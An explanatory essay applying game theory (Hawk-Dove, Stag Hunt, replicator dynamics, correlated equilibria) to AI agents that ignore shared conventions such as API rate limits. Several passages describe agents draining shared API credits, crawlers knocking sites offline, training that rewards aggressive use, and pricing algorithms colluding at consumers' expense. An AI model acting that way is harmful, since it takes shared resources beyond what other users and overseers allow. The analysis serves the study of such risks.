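# What happens when aggressive AI agents ignore shared conventions: spread, mixed equilibria and outcomes

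## What does it mean for an AI agent to ignore a shared convention?

A convention is a rule that users of a shared resource expect one another to follow, whether or not any authority enforces it. For example, computers on a wireless channel wait for a moment after their signals collide, and senders on the internet slow down when a link fills up. Engineers call this backoff. Each user takes less than it could, and in return the resource keeps working for everyone. An agent's strategy is aggressive if it takes more than the convention allows or yields less than the convention requires, and restrained if it follows the convention. Once some agents are aggressive, their strategy may spread until nobody yields, or the population may settle into a stable mix of aggressive and restrained agents. Game theorists and network engineers have long studied which of these happens and how well off everyone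 is afterwards. The same questions now apply to AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions or writes the strategy that chooses them.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that send requests to the same API, which lets one program use another's service. The provider limits the rate of requests. Each assistant can send many requests for its own user or hold back so that the service stays available, and if too many assistants send many requests, the provider slows everyone down. The assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. They also act too fast for users to approve each decision, so a user gives a general instruction and the assistant makes the individual decisions.

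In game theory, the assistants are players. A strategy is a player's complete rule for choosing, which may depend on earlier events. A payoff is what the player gets from the outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts independently and without communication, which is close to the assistants' situation.

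Two of the games in the paper by Willis and colleagues fit the API well. In the first, which might represent a service that slows gradually, each assistant that holds back adds 2 units of availability, which all players share equally, and heavy use earns 1 extra unit for the assistant's own user. In the second, the service works only if enough assistants hold back. A working service is worth 2 units to each player, and heavy use again adds 1. The table applies these rules to four assistants, with a threshold of two in the second game. Each entry is one assistant's payoff, given what the other three do. The paper puts no numbers on the API, so the table is an illustration and not one of its results.

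| Others that hold back | Gradual slowdown: hold back | Gradual slowdown: use heavily | Threshold: hold back | Threshold: use heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

With a gradual slowdown, an assistant gets half a unit more from heavy use than from holding back in every row. The only Nash equilibrium is for all four assistants to use the API heavily, and each then gets 1. If all four held back, each would get 2. Welfare, the total payoff of all the players, is therefore 4 instead of 8. This game is a social dilemma, meaning that each agent gains by taking more but all are worse off if they all do.

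With the threshold, universal heavy use is still an equilibrium, because an assistant that held back alone would lose its 1 unit without keeping the service up. A mix of two restrained and two aggressive assistants is also an equilibrium. A restrained assistant that switched would bring the service down and fall from 2 units to 1, and an aggressive one that switched would fall from 3 to 2. Welfare in this mix is 10, compared with 8 under universal restraint. Aggression is therefore not always wasteful, because when the resource has slack, a convention that asks everyone to hold back leaves some of it unused.

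### Two meanings of "mixed equilibrium"

The outcome with two assistants of each kind is a mixed-population equilibrium, in which some agents are always aggressive and others are always restrained. "Mixed equilibrium" can also mean a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each agent chooses randomly between the actions with set probabilities, and no agent gains by changing its own probabilities.

In a large crowd, agents that are each aggressive a third of the time can look the same from outside as a crowd in which a third of the agents are always aggressive. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) points out that if every agent randomises with the same probabilities, the overall shares of the actions match those probabilities. A provider that watched only the total load from a million clients could not tell the two cases apart. However, *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing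 cheating mutants* (2010), which models organisms that divide their time between feeding and reproducing, treats the two cases as interchangeable in linear problems (roughly, where payoffs change in proportion to the shares) but not in general.

A threshold is not linear, and with four assistants the two readings give different results. Suppose each assistant holds back with the same probability *p*. Holding back lowers its payoff by 1 unit, and raises it by 2 only when exactly one of the other three also holds back, because only then does its choice affect whether the service works. The probability of that is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and an assistant would be indifferent between its two actions only if this were one half. It never exceeds 4/9, so there is no equilibrium in which all four randomise with the same probability, although the equilibrium with fixed roles exists.

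If a working service is worth 3 units instead of 2, randomised equilibria appear. In the better of them, each assistant holds back about 55 per cent of the time. In about 24 per cent of rounds, fewer than two hold back by chance and the service fails. Welfare averages about 10.9, against 14 with fixed roles. The type of equilibrium matters to anyone deploying agents because fixed roles avoid the outages but leave the same users with less every time, whereas randomising treats users alike on average.

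Language models are also bad at randomising. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, with no opponent and nothing at stake. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each picked the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies, and the other four models nearly always did. Giving the models a tool that returned random numbers largely fixed this, reducing the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. But in a game where the models had to work out the right mix themselves, some of them often did not use the tool. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, likewise found that models could work out the correct mixed strategy and then fail to carry it out.

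This could cause serious problems for the API. An operator who tells an assistant to hold back 45 per cent of the time may get one that never holds back. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) notes that a mixed-strategy equilibrium depends on agents randomising independently. If every operator uses the same model with the same instruction, all the assistants may instead err in the same direction at once. Foster leaves open whether such biases persist across deployments. Where the right probability is known, the operator can easily correct the bias by stating that probability and supplying a random-number generator.

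In an intermediate arrangement, each player draws a fixed policy at the start and follows it forever. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) distinguishes these players from those that randomise afresh at every decision. Some LLM agents resemble the players with a fixed policy. In the set-up of Willis and colleagues, a model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into code, which runs without further calls to the model. Much of the randomness enters when the model writes the strategy, so a population of such agents is closer to a mix of fixed types than to a group of players that randomise at every decision.

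### How a strategy spreads

A population can settle at an equilibrium, but whether it gets there depends on who changes strategies and why. A population of AI agents can reach one by three routes.

Willis and colleagues model users who copy one another. Users tell a peer which LLM they use, what general attitude they asked it to adopt and roughly how satisfied they are, but not the strategy itself, which a user typically cannot see. A user then adopts the peer's set-up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how much better the peer did on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is 50 per cent if the peer did equally well and about 62 per cent if the peer did better by 0.5. Copying that depends on a peer's success in this way is called payoff-biased imitation. Other models use a stricter rule. In one by Nowak and May, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary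 Game Theory*, each player takes over the strategy of its most successful neighbour. Real users switch less readily than either rule implies because of brand loyalty and switching costs, which Willis and colleagues acknowledge they leave out.

A user who imitates copies a peer who earned more, without considering how switching will change the payoffs. In the earlier threshold game with two assistants of each kind, the restrained assistants earn 2 and the aggressive ones earn 3. If a user switches from a restrained assistant to an aggressive one, the service fails and the new assistant earns only 1. Imitation can therefore break up an equilibrium that no player would leave after calculating the result.

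Developers can also spread a strategy by choosing or training for whatever wins. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, credits much of the recent progress in agents to targeted training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method rewards a model for results that a program can check. If the reward counts finished tasks but ignores the delay that the agent imposes on other users of a service, training would favour aggressive use of the service even if nobody asked for it. This is an inference from how the method works. It seems clearer that training can spread a strategy faster than copying, because a new version of a model can change many agents at once, while copying works user by user. Developers can also prevent this spread by rejecting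 an aggressive strategy before release.

Finally, agents can learn during play. An LLM agent observes the outcome of its actions and revises its plan, so its conduct may change within a single task. Reid and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that see others over-extracting a resource may extract more themselves, which depletes it faster. Learning does not always lead to aggression. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit channel of communication. The sellers had in effect learned restraint towards each other, at motorists' expense. Welfare in the sense used above covers only the players, so the outcome would count as a success by that measure, and effects on outsiders need to be assessed separately.

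### Aggression, ignorance and error

The word "aggressive" describes what a strategy does to the resource, whatever anyone intended. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the distinction with two driving examples. In the first, a self-driving car has to know local conventions, such as which side of the road to use. A car that gets this wrong lacks information and gains nothing from its mistake. In the second, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver would let them pass, but not if one of them is going to take the space as soon as it opens. A car that passes and takes the space gains because the waiting driver gave way.

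API providers often attach headers to their responses that state how many requests remain or how long to wait before trying again. *HiveMind* (2026), a system that schedules the requests of several LLM agents, reads these headers and by default pauses the agents when less than a tenth of the allowance is left. A client whose author never wrote code to read the headers will keep sending requests. In the provider's log, it may look just like a client whose author read the documentation and decided to ignore it. Some services send no such headers, so their clients have no signal to obey.

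An agent may also misapply a rule it knows. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it at runtime. An agent told to finish a job quickly and to be considerate of a shared service may balance the two in a way its user did not want. It also does not know an organisation's standards of conduct unless somebody supplies them.

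Clear instructions and working code can correct an agent that ignores a convention out of ignorance, but deliberate aggression continues until it no longer benefits the aggressor. One way to tell the two apart is to state the rule plainly, make sure the agent can detect the signal, and see whether the heavy use continues. Motive matters less to how a strategy spreads, because users who copy whatever works will copy a careless client as readily as a greedy one. Both also put the same load on the resource. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

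### Why the question arises now

Conventions matter most where nobody can give orders, and agents are starting to operate in such settings. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that all the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change the rules for all. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment on agreed terms, as in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties and there is no central authority.

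According to industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted, systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026. But agents can interfere with each other without being deliberately connected. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a pool of API credits, which resets each day. Each agent spends freely whenever that advances its task, so the credits run out well before the reset and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used few credits. Consumers can also deploy agents without consulting a risk department, and since January 2026 a Mastercard service in Australia has let some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

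Reid and colleagues conclude, from argument rather than measurement, that voluntary restraint does not solve the problem, because counterparties that show no restraint quickly extract more than an organisation whose agents respect the resource. They do not separate the question of whether aggressive agents earn more than restrained ones from the question of whether a restrained agent would gain by becoming aggressive. In the example of the four assistants, an aggressive assistant earns more than a restrained one in the same group under either payoff rule. The restrained assistant would gain by becoming aggressive if the slowdown is gradual, but it would lose if there is a threshold and only two assistants are still holding back.

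## When does an aggressive strategy spread, and where does it stop?

When one agent switches strategy in a very large population, conditions barely change for the others, whereas in a group of four assistants they change for everyone. In the large population, an agent therefore does best to adopt whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff. If *x* is the share of agents that are aggressive, from 0 to 1, the population's direction can be worked out from *A*(*x*), the payoff of an aggressive agent, and *R*(*x*), the payoff of a restrained one. If agents tend to move towards the strategy with the higher payoff, *x* rises wherever *A*(*x*) is greater than *R*(*x*) and falls wherever it is smaller.

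Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, drew these payoffs as two curves and applied them to choices such as wearing a helmet, keeping to a whaling quota and leashing a dog. One of his examples is a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the other players did. Schelling assumed at first that everyone is in the same position and that payoffs depend only on how many people choose each option. His horizontal axis counts the people who make the restrained choice, so his diagrams are mirror images of the ones described here.

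### Four possible outcomes

If agents meet at random in pairs, each type's average payoff is what it earns against aggressors and against the other type, weighted by their shares of the population. Plotted against the share of aggressors, the two payoffs are straight lines that cross at most once. Comparing them when aggressors are rare and when they are common therefore shows whether aggression can spread from a small share and whether it stops before taking over.

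| When aggressors are rare, they earn | When aggressors are common, they earn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| less than restrained agents | less than restrained agents | Aggression dies out |
| more | more | Aggression takes over |
| more | less | The population settles at a stable mix |
| less | more | Aggression takes over only above a tipping share |

A stable mix arises when aggression works best against agents that yield. The first aggressors meet mostly yielding agents, but as their number grows, they meet each other more often. Network researchers expect such a mix between CUBIC and BBR, two algorithms that control how fast computers send data over the internet. A tipping share arises when restraint is worthwhile only if enough others are restrained too. Schelling's example is carrying a visible weapon, which a person may want to do if everyone else is armed but not otherwise.

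Curves that bend can cross more than once. In Schelling's example, committee members don't want to attend a meeting if there will be no quorum, find it worth attending when one more person might make a difference, and can safely skip it when plenty of others are going. The API with a threshold had two equilibria because it has the same structure.

### A stable mix: the Hawk-Dove game

The best-known model of a stable mix comes from biology. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) sought to explain why animals of the same species so often fight by rules that limit injury. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Such restraint is good for the species, but Sigmund (2011) argues in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* that this benefit is not enough to explain it.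 An animal that ignored the rules and killed its rivals should leave more offspring, so its readiness to escalate should spread even if the species suffers.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, reduced the problem to two strategies for animals competing in pairs for a prize worth *V*. An aggressive animal, or Hawk, escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A restrained animal, or Dove, only displays and retreats if its opponent escalates. An injury lowers an animal's payoff by *C* (*D* in the paper). When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets *V* and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves are equally likely to win without a fight, so each averages *V*/2.

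If a share *x* of the population plays Hawk, the average payoffs are:

- *A*(*x*) = *x*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *x*)*V*
- *R*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)*V*/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives the aggressor's advantage, (*V* − *xC*)/2. This is positive when aggressors are rare, falls as *x* rises, and reaches zero at *x* = *V*/*C*. If the prize is worth less than the harm from an injury, the population settles with a share *V*/*C* of aggressors. If the prize is worth more, aggressors do better at every share and take over.

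If a prize adds 4 to an agent's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, an aggressive agent averages 4 − 7*x* and a restrained one 2 − 2*x*, where *x* is the share of agents that are aggressive. These payoffs are equal at *x* = 0.4, where each agent averages 1.2. If all agents were restrained, each would average 2.

A higher injury cost can leave everyone better off because agents fight less often. If an injury costs 20 instead of 10, only a fifth of the agents are aggressive at equilibrium and the average payoff rises to 1.6. This holds only when *C* is above *V*. If *C* is below *V*, everyone fights anyway and a higher cost only lowers the average payoff. A more valuable prize may bring no benefit, because losses from extra fighting can cancel out the extra value. With an injury cost of 10, raising the prize from 4 to 6 increases the aggressive share from 40 to 60 per cent and leaves the average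 payoff at exactly 1.2.

Aggression can also die out in this game if it carries a heavy penalty from the start. Suppose every aggressive agent loses 3 points per contest, whoever it meets. Even a lone aggressor then nets only 1, compared with 2 for restraint, and its payoff falls further as more agents become aggressive.

### Takeover and tipping

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an aggressive agent earns more than a restrained one whatever the others do. In Sigmund's version, each of two players can give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars to itself. If both give, each gains 10. If only one gives, it loses 5 and the other gains 15. If neither gives, both get nothing. Giving is the restrained strategy and keeping the money is the aggressive one. In a large population where a share *x* is aggressive, an aggressive agent earns 15 − 15*x* dollars and a restrained one earns 10 − 15*x*. The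 aggressive agent is always 5 dollars ahead, so aggression spreads to the whole population and everyone earns nothing, although each would have earned 10 dollars if all had given.

A group can still benefit from restraint if its members stick to it. Schelling calls a coalition viable when its members do better than they would if everyone were aggressive, even though outsiders benefit without contributing. With Sigmund's numbers, a coalition of restrained agents is viable once it includes more than a third of the population. But each member would earn 5 dollars more by leaving, so the coalition needs some way to keep them.

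In the Stag Hunt, the aggressive strategy spreads only if enough hunters already use it. Two hunters who both stay at their posts catch a stag, worth 3 to each. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare is certain to get 2, and a hunter left waiting alone gets nothing. Leaving is the aggressive strategy because it contributes less to the common effort than the convention requires. If a share *x* of hunters leave, those who stay average 3(1 − *x*) and those who leave always get 2, so leaving is the better choice once *x* exceeds one third. If 20 per cent leave, those who stay average 2.4, and the deserters have reason to come back. If 40 per cent leave, those who stay average only 1.8, and desertion spreads until everyone gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if all stayed.

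The tipping share, the proportion of aggressive agents above which aggression spreads, may be very low. Sigmund gives a coordination game in which two restrained players get 2 each and two aggressive ones get 1 each. When a restrained player meets an aggressive one, the restrained player loses 100 and the aggressive one gets nothing. The tipping share is 2/103, or just under 2 per cent. Greed cannot explain the collapse, because an aggressive player who meets a restrained one would have got 2 by showing restraint. Above the tipping share, agents abandon restraint because it has become too dangerous.

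This kind of convention is easier to maintain than restraint in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because once enough agents follow it, nobody gains by breaking it. Schelling points out that communication may be enough to establish it if everyone expects everyone else to comply. But a population that has settled on aggression can get stuck there, because no agent gains by switching alone. In the Stag Hunt above, hunters do better by staying at their posts only when more than two thirds of them do so.

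### Which crossing points are stable

The curves show the direction of change but not its speed. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describe a standard model, the replicator equation, which for two strategies is:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*A*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)]

The left-hand side is the rate at which the aggressive share changes. The equation assumes that a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its current size times its payoff advantage, which is its payoff minus the population average. The average is *xA*(*x*) + (1 − *x*)*R*(*x*), so an aggressor's payoff exceeds it by (1 − *x*)[*A*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)]. Multiplying by *x* gives the equation.

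Biologists use the equation for strategies that animals inherit, but copying works in much the same way. The chance that a user compares results with someone using the other strategy is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), and more users then switch to the strategy with the higher payoff than away from it. The copying rule of Willis and colleagues, applied to average payoffs in a large population, changes the speed of the spread but not its direction or the resting points.

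The share stops changing at 0, at 1 and wherever the curves cross. A resting point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. A crossing is stable only if the aggressors' advantage changes from positive to negative as *x* rises. In the Hawk-Dove example, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 5*x*). The rate is +0.105 at a share of 30 per cent and −0.125 at 50 per cent, so the population returns to 40 per cent from either side. In the Stag Hunt, the rate is −0.021 at 30 per cent and +0.048 at 40 per cent, so the population moves away from the crossing at one third, although that point is also a Nash equilibrium.

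The same test applies to populations with no aggressors or only aggressors. A Hawk-Dove population with no aggressors stays that way because there are no aggressors to copy, but it is unstable because the first one to appear earns twice as much as the others.

Biologists had a test for stability before the replicator equation existed. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Write *E*(*J*, *I*) for the payoff of strategy *J* against strategy *I*. Then *I* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *J*, one of two conditions holds:

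- *E*(*I*, *I*) is greater than *E*(*J*, *I*), so the newcomer does worse against the established strategy; or
- *E*(*I*, *I*) equals *E*(*J*, *I*), but *E*(*I*, *J*) is greater than *E*(*J*, *J*), so the newcomer does worse once it starts to meet its own kind.

The second condition matters for mixed strategies. Suppose that every agent in the Hawk-Dove example escalates with probability 0.4. Any newcomer then averages 1.2 against them, as they do against each other, so the first condition cannot exclude it. But against a newcomer that escalates with any other probability *q*, the established strategy earns 5(0.4 − *q*)² more than the newcomer earns against its own kind. For example, a newcomer that always escalates averages −3 against its own kind, while the established strategy averages −1.2 against it. A population of fixed types with 40 per cent Hawks is also stable. With more than two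 basic strategies, however, Maynard Smith and Parker warn that the second condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a population of fixed types to be stable.

Evolutionary stability protects a strategy only against rare alternatives. In the Stag Hunt, universal restraint is evolutionarily stable, but it collapses if aggressors suddenly make up more than a third of the population. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this threshold the invasion barrier. The limitation is more serious for software agents than for animals, because a single model update could push the share of aggressors past the barrier, whereas a new strategy in animals usually starts with a single mutant.

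### What a stable mix is worth

The first aggressor in the Hawk-Dove example earns 4 instead of 2. The gain shrinks as others follow, and once about 29 per cent of agents are aggressive, an aggressor earns only the 2 that everyone had at the start. Aggression still spreads, because restrained agents now earn only 1.43. It stops at 40 per cent, where both strategies earn 1.2. No agent can then earn more by switching strategy alone, but all of them, including the aggressors, are worse off than when nobody was aggressive.

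The loss comes entirely from fights. One agent always wins the prize of 4, so without injuries the average payoff would be 2. At equilibrium, 16 per cent of contests are between two aggressors, one of whom loses 10 through injury. Across all contests, these injuries reduce the average payoff per agent by 0.8.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. At a stable mix in a large population, aggressive and restrained agents earn the same. So if restrained agents lose when others become aggressive, everyone earns less at that mix than they would if all were restrained. Schelling used payoff curves to make the same point. When everyone benefits from other people's restraint, and some of the aggressors in a stable mix become restrained, everyone gains, including those who switched.

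The harm from a mix of aggressive and restrained agents depends on how much aggression hurts the restrained ones. Schelling's tow cable example shows a harmless mix. A stranded driver needs only one cable, which can come from either car, so a driver who carries one is equally well off however many others do. Drivers stop buying cables once relying on other people's is just as good, and everyone is then as well off as if all drivers had cables. If fewer drivers carried them, those without could be much worse off.

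At the other extreme, competition can use up the prize's whole value. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) analysed contests in which neither side can hurt the other and the one that persists longer wins. Both sides lose equally by waiting, and each can choose how long to wait, so aggression is a matter of degree. No fixed limit is stable, because an opponent could win by waiting slightly longer or, if the limit were very high, do better by leaving at once. In the stable mix, contestants give up at a constant rate, at which the expected gain from waiting another moment equals the loss from waiting.

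If waiting longer never changes an agent's expected payoff, then every agent averages 0, the payoff from leaving immediately, however large the prize. By contrast, two contestants who tossed a coin for a prize worth 4 would average 2 each. The prize's value here is the advantage of winning over losing, so a payoff of 0 means that the animals do no better on average than if they had conceded every contest, not that they starve.

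Sometimes a group does better when only some of its members show restraint. Schelling describes a scheme to reduce congestion in which people drive three days a week and take the train on the other two. If most of the congestion has gone by the time three quarters of drivers take part, making the rest comply does more harm than good. He suggests allowing four days of driving instead, so that everyone can comply without waste. The API with a threshold could also tolerate some aggressors, but they could keep their extra unit only because the service would have failed if any one of the restrained assistants had stopped holding back. In a large population, a single agent's restraint rarely makes that difference.

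### Small groups, unequal agents and agents that react

In a large population of similar agents with two fixed strategies, the curves determine whether aggression spreads and where it stops. Smaller groups can behave differently. Suppose ten agents play the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, and each meets the other nine equally often. If every agent correctly calculates what it would gain by switching, the group settles at four aggressors, with an average payoff of about 1.33. If agents instead copy whoever earns more, aggression spreads further, because at that point the four aggressors average 1.67 and the others 1.11. It stops at five aggressors, where everyone averages 0.89.

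The difference arises because an aggressor never meets itself, so it faces one aggressor fewer than a restrained agent does. Its payoff is therefore higher than a restrained agent would get by switching to aggression. In a large population this advantage disappears, and both methods lead to a share of 40 per cent and a payoff of 1.2.

Chance also matters more in small groups. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the replicator equation applies to an infinitely large population or to averages over many populations. Ten agents that copy each other with some randomness may all end up with the same strategy by luck, and if they only copy, the other strategy cannot return. Small groups are especially easy to tip when the tipping share is low. In a group of 50 playing Sigmund's coordination game, one faulty agent is enough to make aggression the better choice for all the others.

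Agents may also differ in what they stand to lose. Schelling ranks people by how many others must choose restraint before they would choose it too. In one of his diagrams, people differ in how much they benefit from other people's restraint. The 40 per cent who benefit most are restrained, the rest are not, and neither group wants to change. As much as 80 per cent of the population could form a coalition whose members would all gain, but their individual incentives don't lead them to form it. A mix of aggressive and restrained agents therefore doesn't prove that the payoffs have the Hawk-Dove form, because the two groups may have different interests. If contestants can see a difference between them, such as which one arrived first, they can also use it to decide who yields, and a stable mix need not arise.

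Strategies that respond to an opponent have the most effect on how far aggression spreads. In their original study, Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests in which animals took turns to make a conventional move, make a dangerous attack or retreat. Each attack had a 10 per cent chance of causing serious injury. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and gained up to 20 for the time saved in a short contest. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Three of these were Mouse, which never attacked and fled if attacked, Hawk, which always attacked, and Retaliator, which fought conventionally but struck back when attacked.

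Maynard Smith and Price's average payoffs imply that a population of only Mice and Hawks has a stable mix of about 57 per cent Hawks, with both strategies averaging 23.6 points. Retaliators averaged 29 points against each other, while Hawks averaged −18.1 against Retaliators, so a few Hawks could not spread in a population of Retaliators. This depends on the defender surviving the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price note that if a dangerous move caused serious injury 90 per cent of the time, striking first would be the better strategy and Hawk would become evolutionarily stable.

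Retaliation has a weakness even when attacks are less deadly. In a population where nobody attacks, Mouse does as well as Retaliator, so Mouse's share can drift upwards by chance. Once that share passes about 7 per cent, Retaliator does worse than Prober-Retaliator, a strategy that occasionally attacks without provocation, backs off if the opponent hits back and presses on if it does not. Even agents that follow a convention perfectly can make it worthwhile for others to test it if they never enforce it.

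The outcome also depends on the starting population. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves later found a second stable outcome for the same set of strategies, a mix of Hawks and Bullies. Bullies attack but back down when the opponent fights back. With the payoffs from the 1973 simulation, the mix is about 58 per cent Hawks, and everyone averages 20.4 points. A lone Retaliator among them would average only 11.4, because it gets into too many fights with Hawks. The same payoffs can therefore support a peaceful population averaging 29 points or a violent one averaging about 20, and a few newcomers using any of the other strategies cannot turn the violent population into the peaceful one.

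## Which conventions hold when one agent ignores them?

Whether a convention survives an aggressor depends on what it requires. A tie-breaking rule, such as giving way to the car on the right at a junction, settles who yields when two agents want the same thing. A rule of restraint requires everyone to take less, as when assistants limit their requests to a busy API. A collusive rule also requires everyone to take less, but at the expense of outsiders, as when petrol stations keep their prices high. A lone aggressor usually loses by ignoring a tie-breaking rule and often gains by ignoring a rule of restraint. When it breaks a collusive rule, outsiders may gain.

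### Rules about who yields

Some conventions only help people to match each other's choices. Drivers care little whether their country drives on the left or the right, but each wants to be on the same side as everyone else. In *Convention*, first published in 1969, Lewis (2019) built his account on such coordination problems, looking for outcomes in which nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves or somebody else, had acted differently. A driver on the wrong side of the road is in as much danger as anyone else, so few are tempted to drive there. The choice of rule is still arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on most philosophical accounts conventions are "up to us" and are not determined by human nature or the outside world.

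Lewis's condition fails when agents compete for a prize, because the loser would have been better off if the winner had yielded. Later philosophers have proposed broader definitions of convention that cover such cases. A rule can still prevent a fight. Under one such rule, which biologists call the Bourgeois strategy, an agent fights if it arrived first and yields if it arrived second. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury takes away 10, as in the earlier Hawk-Dove example, and each agent arrives first half the time. The table gives an agent's average payoff.

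| Strategy | Against a follower of the rule | Against an agent that always fights |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 2 | −1.5 |
| Always fight | 0.5 | −3 |
| Always yield | 1 | 0 |

Followers never fight each other, so they average 2. A lone aggressor gets 4 without a fight when it arrives first, but when it arrives second, the owner fights back and the aggressor averages −3. Its overall average is therefore 0.5. If every agent showed restraint, each would also get 2, but the first aggressor among them would get 4.

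If a share *x* of the population is aggressive and the rest follow the convention, followers average 2 − 3.5*x* and aggressors 0.5 − 3.5*x*, so followers always earn 1.5 more. Aggression therefore dies out from any starting share if agents copy whoever earns more. The convention can also spread in a population that has settled at the stable mix of 40 per cent aggressors. The first follower averages 1.2, the same as everyone else, and followers earn more than the others once they begin to meet one another.

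The two agents must agree about which of them came first. If each believes it arrived first, they fight. Once this happens in more than 16 per cent of contests, followers' average payoff falls below the 1.2 they would get without the rule. Software agents that compare timestamps from different clocks could run into this problem. Arriving first matters only because both agents can observe it. The opposite rule, under which the owner leaves, is just as stable in this model, and in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an intruder appears.

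In 1974 Robert Aumann generalised the idea with the correlated equilibrium. A chance event or a mediator assigns each agent an action, and no agent can gain by deviating if the others follow their assignments. Suppose two agents get 6 each if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If they randomise independently at equilibrium, each averages about 4.67.

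A mediator can improve on this by picking one of three plans at random: both agents yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. It tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so it expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from insisting. An agent told to insist knows that the other will yield. Both therefore follow their instructions, and each averages 5. An API provider could act as the mediator by assigning slots.

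### When followers learn and the aggressor does not

The Bourgeois strategy deters aggressors only if owners fight. With the payoffs above, aggressors gain on average if owners fight less than about 57 per cent of the time. An owner that can't tell which challengers are aggressive does better by fighting if fewer than 40 per cent are. But an owner that recognises a challenger that never backs down can expect −3 from fighting and 0 from yielding. If every owner yields to this challenger, the challenger gets 4 in every contest. Anonymity can therefore protect a tie-breaking rule by preventing agents from building a reputation for never yielding.

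Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated contests between players that adapt and players that do not. Two kinds of player used Q-learning, a standard method for learning from experience which action pays better. One represented an AI system and the other a person who feels losses more strongly than gains. A third kind, the "aware human", knew the payoffs from the start and did not learn from the results of its actions. It worked out how an opponent should reply to each action, then chose the one that would suit it best given that reply. Each experiment ran for 50,000 steps.

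One of the games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. If they choose the same event, the player that prefers it earns 3 and the other earns 2. Otherwise both earn nothing. In the version where players could not base their choices on earlier rounds, every learner gave in to the unyielding player, because earning 2 is better than earning nothing. But when two unyielding players met, each insisted on its favourite event and both earned nothing.

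The same thing happened in Chicken, where a player that insists gains 1 from one that yields, and two that insist lose 10 each. The unyielding player had a clear advantage over learners, but two unyielding players kept crashing. Learners that remembered the previous two rounds averaged about 0 against each other in most settings, but an unyielding opponent still forced them into a fixed choice.

An agent can refuse to adapt without being aggressive. In the Stag Hunt without memory, two AI learners ended up hunting the hare. An AI learner paired with the unyielding player, which always hunted the stag, learned to hunt the stag too and earned more.

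Waldner and colleagues used simple learners, not people or language models, in games with two players and two actions. The unyielding player represented the human, so the AI was the one that gave way. The pairs also stayed together long enough for the learner to discover that resistance was useless. Agents in a large anonymous population may never discover this.

Even where pairs last, unyielding players would not take over. Suppose two learners in the Battle of the Sexes are equally likely to settle on either event, so each averages 2.5. If partners meet at random and users copy whichever type earns more, unyielding players spread until they make up a fifth of the population, at which point both types average 2.4. This is a stable mix like the one in the Hawk-Dove game, except that the agents differ in whether they adapt.

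### When a minority never changes its choice

Agents that never adapt can also change the convention of a whole population. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) paired LLM agents at random within a group and had each choose a name, usually a single letter. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent its last few encounters but did not mention that it belonged to a group. With all four models, the whole group still settled on one name.

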